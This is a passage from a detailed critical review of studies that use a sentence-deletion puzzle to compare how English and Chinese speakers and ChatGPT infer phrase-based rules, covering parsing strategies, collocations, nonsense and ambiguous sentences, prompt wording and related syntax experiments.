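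In "The old man looked at the window", a top-down parser opens the verb phrase at "looked", the prepositional phrase at "at" and the noun phrase at "the". A bottom-up parser can't finish any of these phrases until it reaches "window", so it has to hold their pieces in memory until then. Trees that grow to the right like this one, which linguists call right-branching, therefore take less memory to parse top-down than bottom-up. The reverse is true of left-branching trees.

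English is strongly right-branching and Chinese less so. Liu and colleagues therefore propose that English encourages readers to consider a phrase's parent (the larger phrase containing it) first and infer a rule about parents, while Chinese encourages them to start from the smaller parts and infer a rule about the phrase itself. They extend this explanation to language models.

For evidence they point to a brain-imaging study. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Brain Mechanism for Hierarchical Structure Building Universal Across Languages?*, counted how many unfinished pieces each kind of parser would have to hold in memory for a set of spoken stories:

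| Stories | Top-down, average | Bottom-up, average |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.69 | 4.29 |
| English | 4.59 | 5.32 |

They then used the number of steps each parser would take at each word to predict listeners' brain activity, which they measured with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), a technique that tracks blood oxygen. Top-down steps predicted activity better in English, and bottom-up steps did in Chinese.

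This fits the proposal, but the comparison has weaknesses. Nineteen people listened to English stories, and 12 others listened to different stories in Chinese. Annotators marked the Chinese trees by hand, while a computer program produced the English ones. Zhang and colleagues found that the amount of data and the accuracy of the trees contributed to the differences in which brain regions responded.

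Later work has found only part of the proposed difference between the languages. In *Traces in the Brain*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used brain recordings of 49 English speakers and 35 Chinese speakers listening to *The Little Prince* in their own languages. Counts of parsing steps from detailed hand-marked trees tracked activity in the left temporal lobe in both languages. In English, top-down counts also tracked activity in left frontal regions, which supports the proposal, but the paper's summary of findings includes no corresponding bottom-up advantage for Chinese.

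Results from Dutch and Japanese differ. Dutch often puts the verb at the end of its phrase, but in the experiment in *Language-specific neural dynamics extend syntax into the time domain*, top-down counts did better than those of a left-corner parser, which opens a phrase once its first part has arrived. The same paper describes a study of Japanese, where the verb always comes last, in which the left-corner parser did better. The two studies are hard to compare because they measured difficulty in different ways.

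### Does the explanation fit the deletions?

If readers choose a parsing strategy to suit each sentence, the matched sentences count against the explanation. Both versions of the window sentence branch to the right, so both should favour top-down parsing and the parent-category rule, but the Chinese answers went the other way. The explanation holds only if each language sets a general habit that readers apply even to sentences where it doesn't save memory. The bilinguals' answers fit this account if they acquired the English habit along with the language. That condition is slightly awkward for Liu and colleagues, who elsewhere attribute the bilinguals' behaviour to second-language speakers underusing grammatical analysis.

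Of the phrases that Zhang and colleagues classified, about 93 per cent in English and 63 per cent in Chinese branched to the right, so Chinese is not the mirror image of English. The Chinese phrases that branched to the left were mainly noun phrases and their modifiers. Chinese verb phrases mostly branched to the right, and the puzzle depends on what is inside a verb phrase.

The parsing explanation also leaves unexplained why the order in which a reader builds the tree should decide whether the rule uses a phrase's type or its parent's type. The finished tree is the same whichever end the reader starts from, and it contains both types. Memory is a doubtful explanation, because participants saw written sentences in full and could look back at them. It applies even less easily to ChatGPT, whose architecture lets it consult any earlier word in the prompt directly, so it does not have to remember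 unconnected parts of a sentence as a listener does.

### Chinese prepositions and other rival explanations

A simpler possibility is that Chinese readers assign the sentences a different tree structure. "Looked at the window" in Chinese is 看向窗户 (*kàn xiàng chuānghu*), literally "look towards window". All 30 Chinese test sentences in the supplement to *Active use of latent tree-structured sentence representation* have a one-syllable word like 向 (*xiàng*) directly after the verb. These words are less independent than English prepositions. The marker 了 (*le*), which shows that an action is complete and normally attaches to a verb, can follow the verb and this word together, as in 坐在了地上, "sat down on the ground". One of the 30 sentences uses 位于 (*wèiyú*), "to be located in", which dictionaries list as a single verb.

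If a reader takes 看向 as one verb, "window" sits directly inside the verb phrase, as "an idea" does in the demonstration, and both rules delete it. An answer counted towards the node-category rule would then fit either rule, so Chinese and English speakers could be applying the same rule to different syntax trees.

In the review file of *Active use of latent tree-structured sentence representation*, Liu and colleagues suggest something close to this: people may perceive a verb and preposition that often occur together as a chunk. They base this on English sentences and did not repeat the analysis in Chinese because they had no suitable dictionary of word combinations. They also acknowledge that the Chinese treebank's bracketing may not be the best one. The results on Dataset 3 suggest that prepositions are not the full explanation, since its demonstrations removed many types of phrases.

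If 看向 is one verb, the rule "John stops after the verb", which refers to no phrase types, would also produce the split on the matched sentences. It gives "The old man looked" in English, which counts towards the parent-category rule, and 这个老人看向 ("this old man look-towards") in Chinese, which counts towards the node-category rule. On "We put some orders together", it removes two phrases, so the explained ratio excludes the answer instead of counting it against either rule. For people this can only be a modest distortion, since they rarely deleted several words that did not form a phrase.

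The difference may also depend on whether the remaining words form a grammatical sentence. Dropping the prepositional phrase from "His father died of a heart attack" leaves "His father died", which is grammatical, but the Chinese equivalent, 他的父亲死, sounds unfinished without 了. Liu and colleagues assume that people and ChatGPT both tend towards grammatical output, which would favour the parent-category answer more in English than in Chinese.

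Chinese sentences with the prepositional phrase before the verb could help separate these explanations. In 他从学校回来 ("he from school come back"), the preposition 从 (*cóng*) cannot merge with the verb, and dropping "from school" leaves a natural sentence. If Chinese speakers still dropped only "school", neither the merged verb nor the wish for a grammatical remainder could explain it, and a general Chinese preference for the node-category rule would look much more likely. The parsing explanation also predicts that Japanese speakers should favour the node-category rule at least as strongly as Chinese speakers, because Japanese branches to the left far more consistently.

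## Do word meaning, plausibility and the wording of the request change the answer?

If Chinese readers treat 看向 as a single verb, their answers depend on particular words as well as on the shape of the syntax tree. The length of the deleted string, whether the sentence makes sense, and what the puzzle tells the solver about John could also matter. A journal reviewer wanted Liu and colleagues to compare the phrase-based explanation with alternatives like these, as well as with chance.

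### Ten measures of a deletion

The reviewer suggested a rival explanation from dependency grammar, which links each word to the word it depends on instead of grouping words into phrases. In "The old man looked at the window", "the" and "old" depend on "man", and "man" depends on "looked". Speakers of many languages tend to keep linked words close together, so a solver might simply choose the deletion that leaves the shortest links.

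In the review file of *Active use of latent tree-structured sentence representation*, Liu and colleagues define five measures. The first is whether a string is a complete phrase. The second, dependency connectivity, is whether dependency links join all the words in the string without passing through a word outside it. "Man looked" is connected but is not a phrase, and "at the" is neither connected nor a phrase. The third, mean dependency distance, is the average number of positions between linked words. The last two are the number of words in the string and the number of words before it, which don't depend on grammar.

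Liu and colleagues computed each measure for both the deleted and the remaining words, which makes ten per answer. If John says "The old man looked", they come out as follows (the distances count only links inside each string):

| Measure | Deleted: "at the window" | Remaining: "The old man looked" |
|---|---|---|
| Complete phrase | yes | no |
| Connected | yes | yes |
| Mean dependency distance | 1.5 | 1.33 |
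| Number of words | 3 | 4 |
| Words before it | 4 | 0 |

They then trained a support vector machine, a program that learns to sort items into two groups, to tell real deletions from randomly chosen strings. The more accurately it sorts them using a given measure, the more the real deletions differ from the random strings on that measure.

The best single measure for telling real deletions from random ones was whether the deleted words formed a phrase, for people in both languages and for ChatGPT in English. For ChatGPT in Chinese, all three grammatical measures did about equally well. Using all ten measures together worked better than using phrase status alone, so real deletions also differ from random ones in other ways.

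The dependency measures did better in Chinese than in English. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is either because Chinese phrases are harder to identify, since the language has no case markers (endings that show a noun's role), or because dependency grammar suits languages with flexible word order.

The dependency measures were also more informative about the remaining words than about the deleted ones. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that solvers look for phrases in what is missing and for dependency links in what is left. However, a phrase is usually a word plus everything that depends on it, so deleting one leaves the rest of the sentence connected. Measuring whether the remaining words are connected is therefore close to measuring whether the deleted words form a phrase. The connectivity measure is more lenient, since "We put" is connected even though producing it from "We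 put some orders together" deletes two phrases. If Chinese answers more often dropped neighbouring phrases together, the connectivity measure would do better there even if solvers used the same strategy.

The comparison also doesn't directly test for the habit of leaving off the ends of sentences, which would often remove a phrase by accident, because no single measure records whether the deleted words reach the end of the sentence.

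### Verbs and their prepositions

The matched sentences are best for checking whether particular words matter, because all 30 test sentences in a language have the same structure and more than 20 people answered most of them. The share of people's phrase deletions that removed only the noun phrase still ranged from none to a third across the English sentences, and much more widely across the Chinese ones.

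Chance could explain much of the spread among the English sentences. If every English sentence had a true rate of 0.15 and 24 people answered each, there would be a nearly 50% chance that at least one of the 30 sentences scored 0, and about the same chance that at least one scored a third or more. The spread among the Chinese sentences is too wide to explain this way.

The correlation between people's and ChatGPT's responses is better evidence that the sentences matter. Sentences that led more people to drop only the noun phrase tended to have the same effect on ChatGPT, with a correlation of 0.447 in English (p = 0.013) and 0.806 in Chinese (p < 0.001). Squaring these correlations shows that people and ChatGPT share about 20 per cent of their variation in English and 65 per cent in Chinese. The lower English figure is partly to be expected, because the English sentences differ so little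 from one another.

One likely cause is collocation, the tendency of some words to appear together. "Look" often takes "at", for example, but "happen" is less closely tied to "on". Using an Oxford dictionary of collocations, Liu and colleagues gave each English verb-preposition pair a strength of 1/K, where K is the number of prepositions the dictionary lists for the verb, or 0 if the dictionary does not list the pair. Both people and ChatGPT tended to keep stronger pairs whole more often, dropping only the noun phrase (r = 0.439, p = 0.015 for people; r = 0.556, p = 0.001 for ChatGPT). So they were more inclined to answer "The old man looked at" than "The accident happened on".

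The p-values probably overstate the certainty because the 30 English sentences are not 30 independent tests. They contain only 14 different verbs and 18 different verb-preposition pairs, with "looked at", "live in", "walks towards" and "lies on" appearing three times each. Participants in this part of the study were the Chinese-English bilinguals. Someone who memorized "look at" as a vocabulary item at school may be more reluctant to split it than someone who grew up with English.

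A solver who drops only "the window" and keeps "looked at" together may still be following grammar rather than word habits, but with a syntax tree that differs from the treebank's. English speakers can say "the window was looked at", as though "look at" were one verb, but not "Saturday night was happened on". Many grammarians therefore treat pairs like "look at" as a special kind of verb.

The same analysis would be possible in Chinese without a collocation dictionary. Counts of neighbouring words in a large body of text, like the ones Mark Liberman describes on Language Log, would show how strongly the words in 看向 and every other pair are associated. The test would be more informative in Chinese because the sentences vary far more.

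### Sentences without meaning

If solvers rely on what words mean, they should struggle when the words make no sense together. Liu and colleagues made nonsense versions of the matched sentences by replacing words with random ones of the same part of speech, and a volunteer picked out those that were meaningless but clearly structured. One of these sentences was "The obvious summer lies on the retrieval". They ran this test only on ChatGPT.

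In the first version of the experiment, the demonstration was a random newspaper sentence whose structure didn't have to resemble the test sentence's. ChatGPT still deleted phrases more often than other strings, but it refused more than a third of the English puzzles. In one refusal, it said John's style "does not seem to follow any logical pattern or rule".

In their preprint, Liu and colleagues cited results from nonsense sentences as confirmation that ChatGPT relies mainly on syntax. A reviewer thought these results were evidence against that claim, because removing meaningful word combinations had sharply reduced the constituent rate in both languages. The reviewer recommended softening the claim or moving the results to the supplement. Liu and colleagues did both and agreed that word and grammar cues are intertwined in the task.

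Liu and colleagues also reran the experiment with demonstrations from the matched sentences, so that both sentences in a puzzle had a subject, a verb and something after the verb. ChatGPT now answered most of the puzzles, its constituent rate rose above 0.7, and it again favoured the parent-category rule in English and the node-category rule in Chinese. Since the test sentences were still nonsense, much of the earlier difficulty must have come from the mismatch between demonstration and test. Liu and colleagues call the new rate comparable to that on the meaningful matched sentences, but in the preprint ChatGPT's rate on those was 0.87 in English and 0.43 in Chinese. If the new rate was above 0.7 in both languages, ChatGPT oddly did better in Chinese on nonsense sentences than on meaningful ones.

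The sentences are also not completely nonsensical. Liu and colleagues write that they replaced every content word, but the English list in the supplement keeps all 30 verbs and their prepositions, and the Chinese list does much the same. For example, "The old man looked at the window" became "The common effort looked at the trading". A solver who relies on familiar pairs such as "looked at", or who uses small words as cues and deletes everything from "on" to the end, could therefore behave the same way on these sentences as on the originals.

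Some of the sentences make sense. "The cultures look at the substantial reason" is awkward but interpretable. *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (2026) examined collections of supposedly deviant sentences and found that this problem is common. Many of the sentences made complete sense without any context, and few were pure nonsense. Models from 2025 handled the deviant ones fairly well.

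*Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) compares how well models learn rules that depend on phrases and rules that depend only on word positions. With ordinary English words, the models did better on the phrase-based rules. With invented words, this advantage was significantly smaller but persisted in all the models. This is consistent with the reviewer's view that models use both sources of information and do worse when one disappears. A deletion puzzle with invented verbs and nouns would show whether the same is true of John's puzzle.

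### Sentences with two readings

Meaning can also decide which of two grammatically possible trees a sentence has. In "The guy caught the rat with a scar", the scar belongs to the rat, so "the rat with a scar" is one noun phrase. In "The guy caught the rat with a trap", the guy used the trap to catch the rat, so "the rat" and "with a trap" are separate phrases.

Liu and colleagues used this to test whether solvers take plausibility into account. The demonstration might shorten "The programmer wrote the code" to "The programmer wrote". A solver who drops the whole noun phrase after the verb should then shorten the sentence about the rat with a scar to "The guy caught", but the sentence about the trap to "The guy caught with a trap". They wrote 18 such pairs and collected 12 of another kind, such as "The letter of the writer that had blonde hair arrived this morning" and the same sentence with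 "letter" and "writer" swapped. For these pairs, the demonstration removed the noun phrase after "of", turning "The house of the painter looked odd" into "The house of looked odd".

The score was how often solvers deleted the longer string ("the rat with a scar" or "the writer that had blonde hair"). If solvers use plausibility, they should delete that string more often when it makes sense as a unit.

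| Group | Effect of plausibility | p, clause after "of" | p, phrase with "with" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | none detected | 0.468 | 0.145 |
| Second-language speakers | deleted the longer string more often when it made sense | < 0.001 | 0.008 |
| ChatGPT | deleted it slightly more often when it did not | 0.027 | < 0.001 |

The null result for native speakers is weak evidence that plausibility has no effect on them. After one exclusion, 29 people each answered six puzzles per condition, so the experiment had only 174 answers per condition and could easily have missed a difference of five percentage points. The score also misses some people who used plausibility. "The rat" is a noun phrase inside the larger one "the rat with a scar", so someone who understood the sentence could drop only "the rat" and still follow the node-category rule. The experiment was sensitive enough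 to find an effect in 27 second-language speakers, but a significant result in one group and not in the other does not establish that the groups differ.

By contrast, the p-values for ChatGPT's reversed effect make it look more solid than it is. Each condition had 1,800 answers, but the letter-and-writer puzzle had at most 360 different prompts per condition (12 sentences combined with 30 demonstrations). Because the model ran with almost no randomness, most of those answers were repeats. Also, half of the 18 sentence pairs containing "with" differ in the verb as well as the ending. For example, deleting the longer string leaves "Mom ate" in one sentence and "Mom melted" in its partner, and a model may prefer one of these for reasons unrelated to the chocolate.

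To explain their results, Liu and colleagues suggest that native speakers don't settle which reading is right when the task doesn't require it, and that second-language speakers rely more on word meanings. The researchers attribute ChatGPT's behaviour to combining meaning with grammar incorrectly, and relate it to the gaps in world knowledge that others have found in models trained only on text.

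Other studies suggest that it matters more whether the task asks about meaning. Lee, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Who Relies More on World Knowledge and Bias for Syntactic Ambiguity Resolution*, showed 65 native English speakers sentences such as "The doctor met the son of the woman who had a beard" and asked who had the beard. People chose the plausible person 64 per cent of the time when that person was mentioned first and 88 per cent when mentioned second, nearer to the clause. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 chose the plausible person almost every time. These models are newer than the ChatGPT that Liu and colleagues tested, but their answers make it doubtful that models trained only on text fail to learn who is likely to have a beard.

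Models can also look insensitive to plausibility when a test doesn't ask them directly how they read a sentence. In *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning*, Karakaş (2026) gave 86 Turkish speakers similar sentences and asked a "who" question. Their choices shifted substantially towards the more plausible person. He then compared the probabilities that three language models gave to two continuations, one for each reading. Plausibility had weak, unstable or even reversed effects. Two of the models were small and the language was Turkish, so the contrast with Lee and colleagues has several possible causes. Still, a reversed effect like ChatGPT's is not unusual when a test infers the reading indirectly, and John's puzzle does so very indirectly.

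A cleaner test would use sentences whose grammar allows only one reading. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) has pairs of such sentences that share a structure but differ in plausibility, such as "The cat that the mouse evaded pounced" and "The horse that the elephant neighed at trumpeted". Deletion puzzles with these pairs would show whether implausibility affects the choice of phrase even when only one parse tree is possible.

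### The wording of the puzzle

So far, John has had "a very special way of speaking". Liu and colleagues also tried five other stories with the newspaper sentences of Dataset 1:

| Who or what produces the sentence | What the story adds | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| John, with his special way of speaking | nothing about the kind of change | people and ChatGPT |
| A man who has had a stroke | an injury, and an instruction not to add words | people and ChatGPT |
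| An alien learning the language | he tends to omit words | ChatGPT |
| A child with language difficulties | he often forgets words | ChatGPT |
| A robot | someone programmed it to speak this way | ChatGPT |
| People in a parallel universe | the language itself is different | ChatGPT |

In Bayesian terms, a story changes the prior probabilities of the rules before the solver sees the demonstration. A story about an alien who omits words makes deletion rules far more probable than rules about rephrasing. A story about a robot suggests an exact rule, possibly one as mechanical as counting. A sensible solver could therefore answer differently depending on the story.

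ChatGPT's results varied more across the alien, child and robot stories than people's did. In the preprint, Liu and colleagues wrote that different prompts led to "highly similar results". A reviewer disagreed, saying that the stories substantially affected ChatGPT while people were consistent. Liu and colleagues replied that the differences were matters of degree. With every wording, ChatGPT deleted phrases more often than other strings and preferred different rules in English and Chinese. Liu and colleagues now acknowledge the greater variability in the supplement to *Active use of latent tree-structured sentence representation*.

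The comparison with people is uneven, however, because people saw only the stories about John and the stroke, and none of the three that the reviewer singled out. ChatGPT was also tested on six wordings and people on only two, so an outlier was more likely among ChatGPT's results. People may well be more consistent than ChatGPT, but showing this would require testing them on the stories about the alien, the child and the robot.

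The most striking effect came from the stroke story, which sometimes led ChatGPT to add "uh" and "um" to the man's sentences, although the prompt told it not to add any words. Such an answer counts as "other", which lowers the constituent rate even if ChatGPT also deleted exactly the right phrase. The reviewer objected to treating answers without a deletion as failures to understand the task, and suggested that they might come from a different inference about what the instruction and example require. That seems right for the stroke story, because hesitation is a common effect of a stroke and a solver who takes the story seriously has some reason to include it.

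Other research finds that models also react to changes that carry no information. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of psychological research on language models, cites work in which trivial changes, such as relabelling the answer options, made models change their answers more than 70 per cent of the time. The effects can be smaller. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), paraphrasing a prompt moved models' agreement with the results of human studies by at most 13.3 percentage points, less than changing how the prompt set up the simulated participant did. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) concludes more broadly that a prompt both specifies a task and influences which task the model infers.

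Liu and colleagues' six stories can't separate sensitivity to surface wording from reasonable inference, because each story gives the solver different information. Separating them would take several paraphrases of John's story with the same content. If ChatGPT's constituent rate varied as much between these paraphrases as between the alien and robot stories, its variability would come from surface wording rather than reasonable inference.

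The role-playing led Liu and colleagues to suspect that ChatGPT looks for a plausible way of speaking, while people look for an abstract rule. To check, they used one program to score how close each answer was in meaning to the test sentence, and GPT-4o to judge how grammatical the answer was. ChatGPT's answers generally kept more of the meaning and were more grammatical than people's, especially among answers that did not simply delete words. They think the puzzle, which calls for a broken sentence, may conflict with a model's tendency to write coherent ones.

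Part of the difference may arise because the "other" class includes answers that repeat the test sentence unchanged, which score almost perfectly for both fluency and faithfulness. But some of ChatGPT's answers did rewrite the sentence. In one puzzle from Dataset 3 it answered "Competition in the sale of complete bikes is heating up too", which keeps the gist of the test sentence but is not made by deleting one phrase. Liu and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT took the task to be shortening the sentence. That is a reasonable guess about what John is doing, and a single example of a shortened sentence cannot rule it out.

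## How does performance vary with sentence structure?

John's puzzle has no answer key, so "accuracy" here can only mean agreement with linguists' bracketing. A rate of 0.75 does not mean that a quarter of the answers were mistakes, since an answer like "We put" fits the demonstration but lowers the rate. Comparing rates between kinds of sentence is still useful because it shows where solvers stop removing the units that linguists mark.

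### Rates by type of sentence

The rates for matched sentences in this table come from the preprint by Liu and colleagues, and the rates for the two ambiguous constructions come from the supplement to *Active use of latent tree-structured sentence representation*.

| Material | People | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Matched sentences, English | 0.93 (bilinguals) | 0.87 |
| Matched sentences, Chinese | 0.97 | 0.43 |
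| Newspaper sentences, demonstration removes a noun phrase | at most 0.755 | 0.62 English, 0.47 Chinese |
| Newspaper sentences, demonstration removes any phrase | often below 0.75 | 0.55 English, 0.48 Chinese |
| "The guy caught the rat with a trap" | 0.95 native, 0.98 second-language | 0.99 |
| "The letter of the writer that had blonde hair arrived this morning" | 0.76 native, 0.79 second-language | 0.66 |

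People agree with the linguists far more often on the simple, matched sentences than on the newspaper ones, and so does ChatGPT in English. In Chinese, ChatGPT's agreement rate is low on both and slightly lower on the simple sentences, where people reach 0.97. Sentence complexity therefore can't explain ChatGPT's low agreement rate in Chinese.

In the *Peer Review File*, Liu and colleagues say the human rate on matched sentences was "as high as 0.99", above both figures in the preprint. They don't explain which answers they counted. They may have left out answers that removed nothing. If 2 per cent of the Chinese answers were of this kind, leaving them out would raise 0.97 to 0.99. Or the scoring may have changed during revision. The published supplement gives only "above 0.9", which is the safer figure.

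### Why the matched sentences are easy

The matched sentences differ from the newspaper sentences mainly in structure. They all have a subject, a verb, a preposition and a noun phrase, in that order, so cutting one off before the verb, before the preposition or before the last noun phrase always removes a complete phrase. They are also slightly shorter, with the 30 English test sentences averaging 7.5 words, compared with 8.6 for the newspaper sentences.

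A solver who knows no grammar can do well on the matched sentences by keeping as many words as John kept. John shortens "This boy needs your help" to "This boy needs", so the solver keeps the first three words of every test sentence. "His father died of a heart attack" becomes "His father died", and "The old man looked at the window" becomes "The old man". The deleted words, "of a heart attack" and "looked at the window", are both complete phrases. The sentence lists in the supplement to *Active use of latent tree-structured sentence representation* allow 900 pairings of an English demonstration with a test sentence, and this solver removes a complete phrase in 888 of them, a rate of 0.99, which is higher than people or ChatGPT achieved.

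People probably weren't counting. Counting would reduce sentences like "The old man looked at the window" to the subject alone in 30 per cent of the pairings, whereas people mostly dropped the prepositional phrase. But counting would also drop the prepositional phrase more often than the noun phrase alone (432 pairings against 186), so the parent-category rule's lead on the English matched sentences doesn't rule out counting. The share of answers that kept only the subject would be a better test, and anyone could run it on the matched sentences without access to the treebanks, according to y1ny's notes on the code.

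The sentences containing "with" are better evidence against counting. In all 30 demonstrations that use them, John keeps the first three words, as in "The programmer wrote". But seven of the 18 pairs of test sentences have a one-word subject, so a solver who counted words would answer "Bill cut the" or "Mom ate the", which splits a noun phrase. That solver could score at most 0.61. Native speakers scored 0.95 and ChatGPT 0.99, so neither can have relied on counting words from the start of these sentences.

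### Phrases inside noun phrases

The longer ambiguous sentences, for which John drops the noun phrase after "of", are harder for everyone. In the sentence about the writer with blonde hair, two noun phrases, "the writer" and "the writer that had blonde hair", begin at the same word. Both are in the middle of the sentence, so neither can be removed by cutting off the end. Native speakers' rate falls from 0.95 to 0.76 and ChatGPT's from 0.99 to 0.66.

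This drop is better evidence that structure affects performance than the gap between matched and newspaper sentences, since both ambiguous sets follow a fixed pattern and the same people answered both. It still can't be attributed to a single change, because the sentences with "of" are longer, more deeply nested and have their target in the middle. The human figure is also imprecise (0.76 ± 0.085), as each person answered only 12 puzzles of each kind.

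When Liu and colleagues broke the newspaper results down by phrase type, ChatGPT's constituent rate was lowest, below 0.3 in English, after demonstrations that removed a prepositional phrase from inside a noun phrase. In 41.1 per cent of these trials, ChatGPT removed several separate strings. For example, shortening "The old man looked at the broken window" to "The man looked at the window" would remove both "old" and "broken", so it can't count as deleting one phrase.

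According to the *Peer Review File*, one demonstration used the sentence "Some found it on the screen of a personal computer". Removing "of a personal computer", the prepositional phrase inside a noun phrase, leaves a grammatical sentence, "Some found it on the screen". This type of demonstration therefore defeats the precaution of leaving John with ungrammatical words, and it may lead solvers to just shorten the next sentence. ChatGPT's answer about the sale of complete bikes came from a puzzle of this type.

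If that is the cause, ChatGPT should also do badly after other demonstrations that leave a grammatical sentence, such as "His father died", whatever type of phrase they remove. Testing this would require sorting the answers by whether John's words form a sentence, rather than by grammatical label as in the existing breakdown.

### Two explanations for the drop on complex sentences

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people and models agree less with the treebank on complicated sentences. One is that these sentences have more phrases to choose from. "Some found it on the screen of a personal computer" contains six phrases of two or more words, not counting the whole sentence, while "The old man looked at the window" contains four. If John has just dropped a noun phrase, the solver has to choose between "it", "the screen", "a personal computer" and "the screen of a personal computer".

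Competition alone would not lower the constituent rate, because each of these candidates is a phrase. Liu and colleagues' explanation also relies on some solvers finding the choice too hard and falling back on word order. A solver who drops the last two words removes "personal computer", which the treebank would not normally bracket as a constituent without "a".

The other reason is that a reader may group words differently from the annotators. Someone who thinks of a personal computer as a single thing may deliberately drop "personal computer" as a unit. Grouping also matters in the demonstration, because a solver who doesn't see John's missing words as a unit has no reason to infer a rule about units. Either explanation can therefore account for the same answer to the same puzzle.

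Several kinds of data could separate them:

| Data | If solvers fall back on word order | If solvers group words differently |
|---|---|---|
| Participants also mark which words belong together | Scoring by their own groups changes little | Most misses become hits |
| One sentence with many demonstrations | The dropped words change with the length of John's deletion | The same unusual string keeps coming back |
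| Extra demonstrations that rule out counting | The rate rises | The rate stays about the same |

Liu and colleagues already have some of the data for the second test. They gave people 12 newspaper sentences with 100 demonstrations each, and gave ChatGPT 60 such sentences. They chose both sets evenly from six levels of tree depth, the number of steps from the top of the tree to its lowest word. Plotting the constituent rate against depth would measure the effect of complexity without relying on the forgiving matched sentences. The human data include only two sentences per level, so only a steep trend would be visible.

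The third test has a partial result for ChatGPT, since extra demonstrations clearly helped in English but hardly at all in Chinese. Competition between rules may therefore explain many of the English errors, while different grouping is a possible explanation for the Chinese ones.

Neither reason explains the largest part of people's shortfall well. On Dataset 1, people removed nothing at all more than twice as often as they removed a multiword string that was not a phrase. When they reworded a sentence or repeated it unchanged, they weren't choosing the wrong words to drop. They may have given these answers because the test sentence looked so unlike the demonstration that they couldn't see how to apply the same change. ChatGPT's results on nonsense sentences fit this idea, since it answered far more puzzles when the demonstration had a structure similar to the test sentence's. Giving people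 the matched test sentences with newspaper demonstrations would show whether the same is true of them.

### Questions and tenses

Other sentence transformations do have a correct answer, because English grammar supplies one. To turn "The yaks near my salamanders have amused your unicorn" into a question, a speaker moves "have" to the front. A learner who sees only examples like this could infer either of two rules: move the first auxiliary (a helping verb such as "have"), or move the auxiliary of the main clause. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) calls such examples ambiguous. The rules differ only when another auxiliary comes before the main one:

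| Task | Test sentence | Rule based on structure | Rule based on word order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form a question | My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks. | Haven't my zebras that have admired the newt observed the peacocks? | Have my zebras that admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks? |
| Change past to present | The yak upon my ravens entertained her zebras. | The yak upon my ravens entertains her zebras. | The yak upon my ravens entertain her zebras. |

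In the second task, the structural rule makes the verb agree with its subject, "yak", and the word-order rule makes it agree with the nearest noun, "ravens".

Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, gave ten language models prompts with eight ambiguous examples, or four when longer prompts would not fit. They tested each model on 100 ambiguous sentences and 100 on which the rules give different answers. A model that relies on word order would get all of the first set right and all of the second set wrong. As in John's puzzle, examples that fit both rules can't show which one is intended, so eight examples help no more than one in choosing between the rules.

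Most of the models learned both tasks on ambiguous sentences, but their performance varied widely on sentences where the rules give different answers. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to learn the tasks even on ambiguous sentences. The same version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, was the main model in the deletion study, where it preferred to delete whole phrases after one demonstration. It couldn't reliably form questions after eight, so success on one transformation is a poor guide to success on another. The scoring may have contributed, since a question counted as correct only if its first word was right, and a chat model that opened with a remark would fail even if its question was correct.

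Models trained on more computer code did better, on average, at choosing the structural rule, while model size did not explain the differences well. The most direct comparison is between Llama 2 and CodeLlama, which is Llama 2 with further training on code. CodeLlama did significantly better on questions, although the version tested had about half as many parameters (34 billion against 70 billion). It had also been trained to follow instructions, so the code training may not account for all of the improvement.

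Mueller and colleagues also asked the models to reason in writing before answering, by naming the main subject, the main verb phrase and so on. On questions, this tended to help with ambiguous sentences but not with those for which the rules give different answers. On tenses, it made both kinds of sentence harder. A model can evidently label the parts of a sentence without using the labels in its answer.

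In most of the errors, models moved a positive auxiliary when they should have moved a negative one. In the sentence about the zebras, "have" is positive and also comes first, so a model that moves it may be following the word-order rule, but it could equally have a tendency to start questions with "Have" rather than "Haven't". Swapping the two auxiliaries would help to distinguish these explanations. For "My zebras that haven't admired the newt have observed the peacocks", the word-order rule gives "Haven't" and the tendency gives "Have", which is also the correct answer. An experimenter would need to test both versions to find out whether a model that answers correctly is using the sentence's structure.

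These results are from 2023 and involve models far weaker than today's, so they are more useful for designing tests than for judging what current models can do. The experiment also had no human participants. *Successive-cyclic movement in humans and neural language models* (Koo and Kim, 2026) compares models with human reading data on long-distance questions. It found that three older models did not reproduce the human pattern, but it gave the models no examples to learn from.

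### Training, judging and copying

When a network is trained from scratch on ambiguous examples, its answers reflect the bias of its design, whereas a prompted model's answers reflect everything it learned from its training text. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) trains networks from scratch on 100,000 examples per task, all consistent with both rules. The tasks include forming questions in German, changing tenses in English, and choosing between moving a sentence's object and moving whatever comes second. The untrained GPT-2 in the deletion study belongs with these networks.

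In a third approach, models judge sentences instead of changing them. In *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*, six open models saw ten sentences, five that followed a hidden grammar and five that broke it, and then classified a new one. They did better when the grammar was based on structure than when it was based on word position. This was true in both English and Italian, and the gap was wider for larger models. The experiment follows an earlier one in which German speakers, judging sentences in languages they did not know, also did better with structural grammars.

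The English comparison is not quite fair, though, because part of the advantage for structure may come from familiarity with English. In the structural grammars, the sentences that break the rule end with two words in the wrong order, as in "a woman reads chapter a". A model could reject this because "chapter a" is an unusual pair, without considering phrases. In one of the word-position grammars, the correct sentence is "a woman reads a doesn't chapter", so the model has to accept a sentence that English forbids.

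Invented words can remove this advantage if both answers are equally unfamiliar. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) uses an invented language where a model must choose the right endings for a new word. One candidate answer follows the rule, and the other repeats an ending from the most similar example in the prompt. Each prompt contains new words and endings, and the word in the question never appears among the examples, so memorized words don't help. The same idea could improve the deletion puzzles that give ChatGPT several demonstrations. One demonstration could share most of its words with the test sentence but have a different structure, and the answer would show whether the model had applied a rule or copied the most similar example.

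## Do the deletions show that a sentence is represented as a tree?

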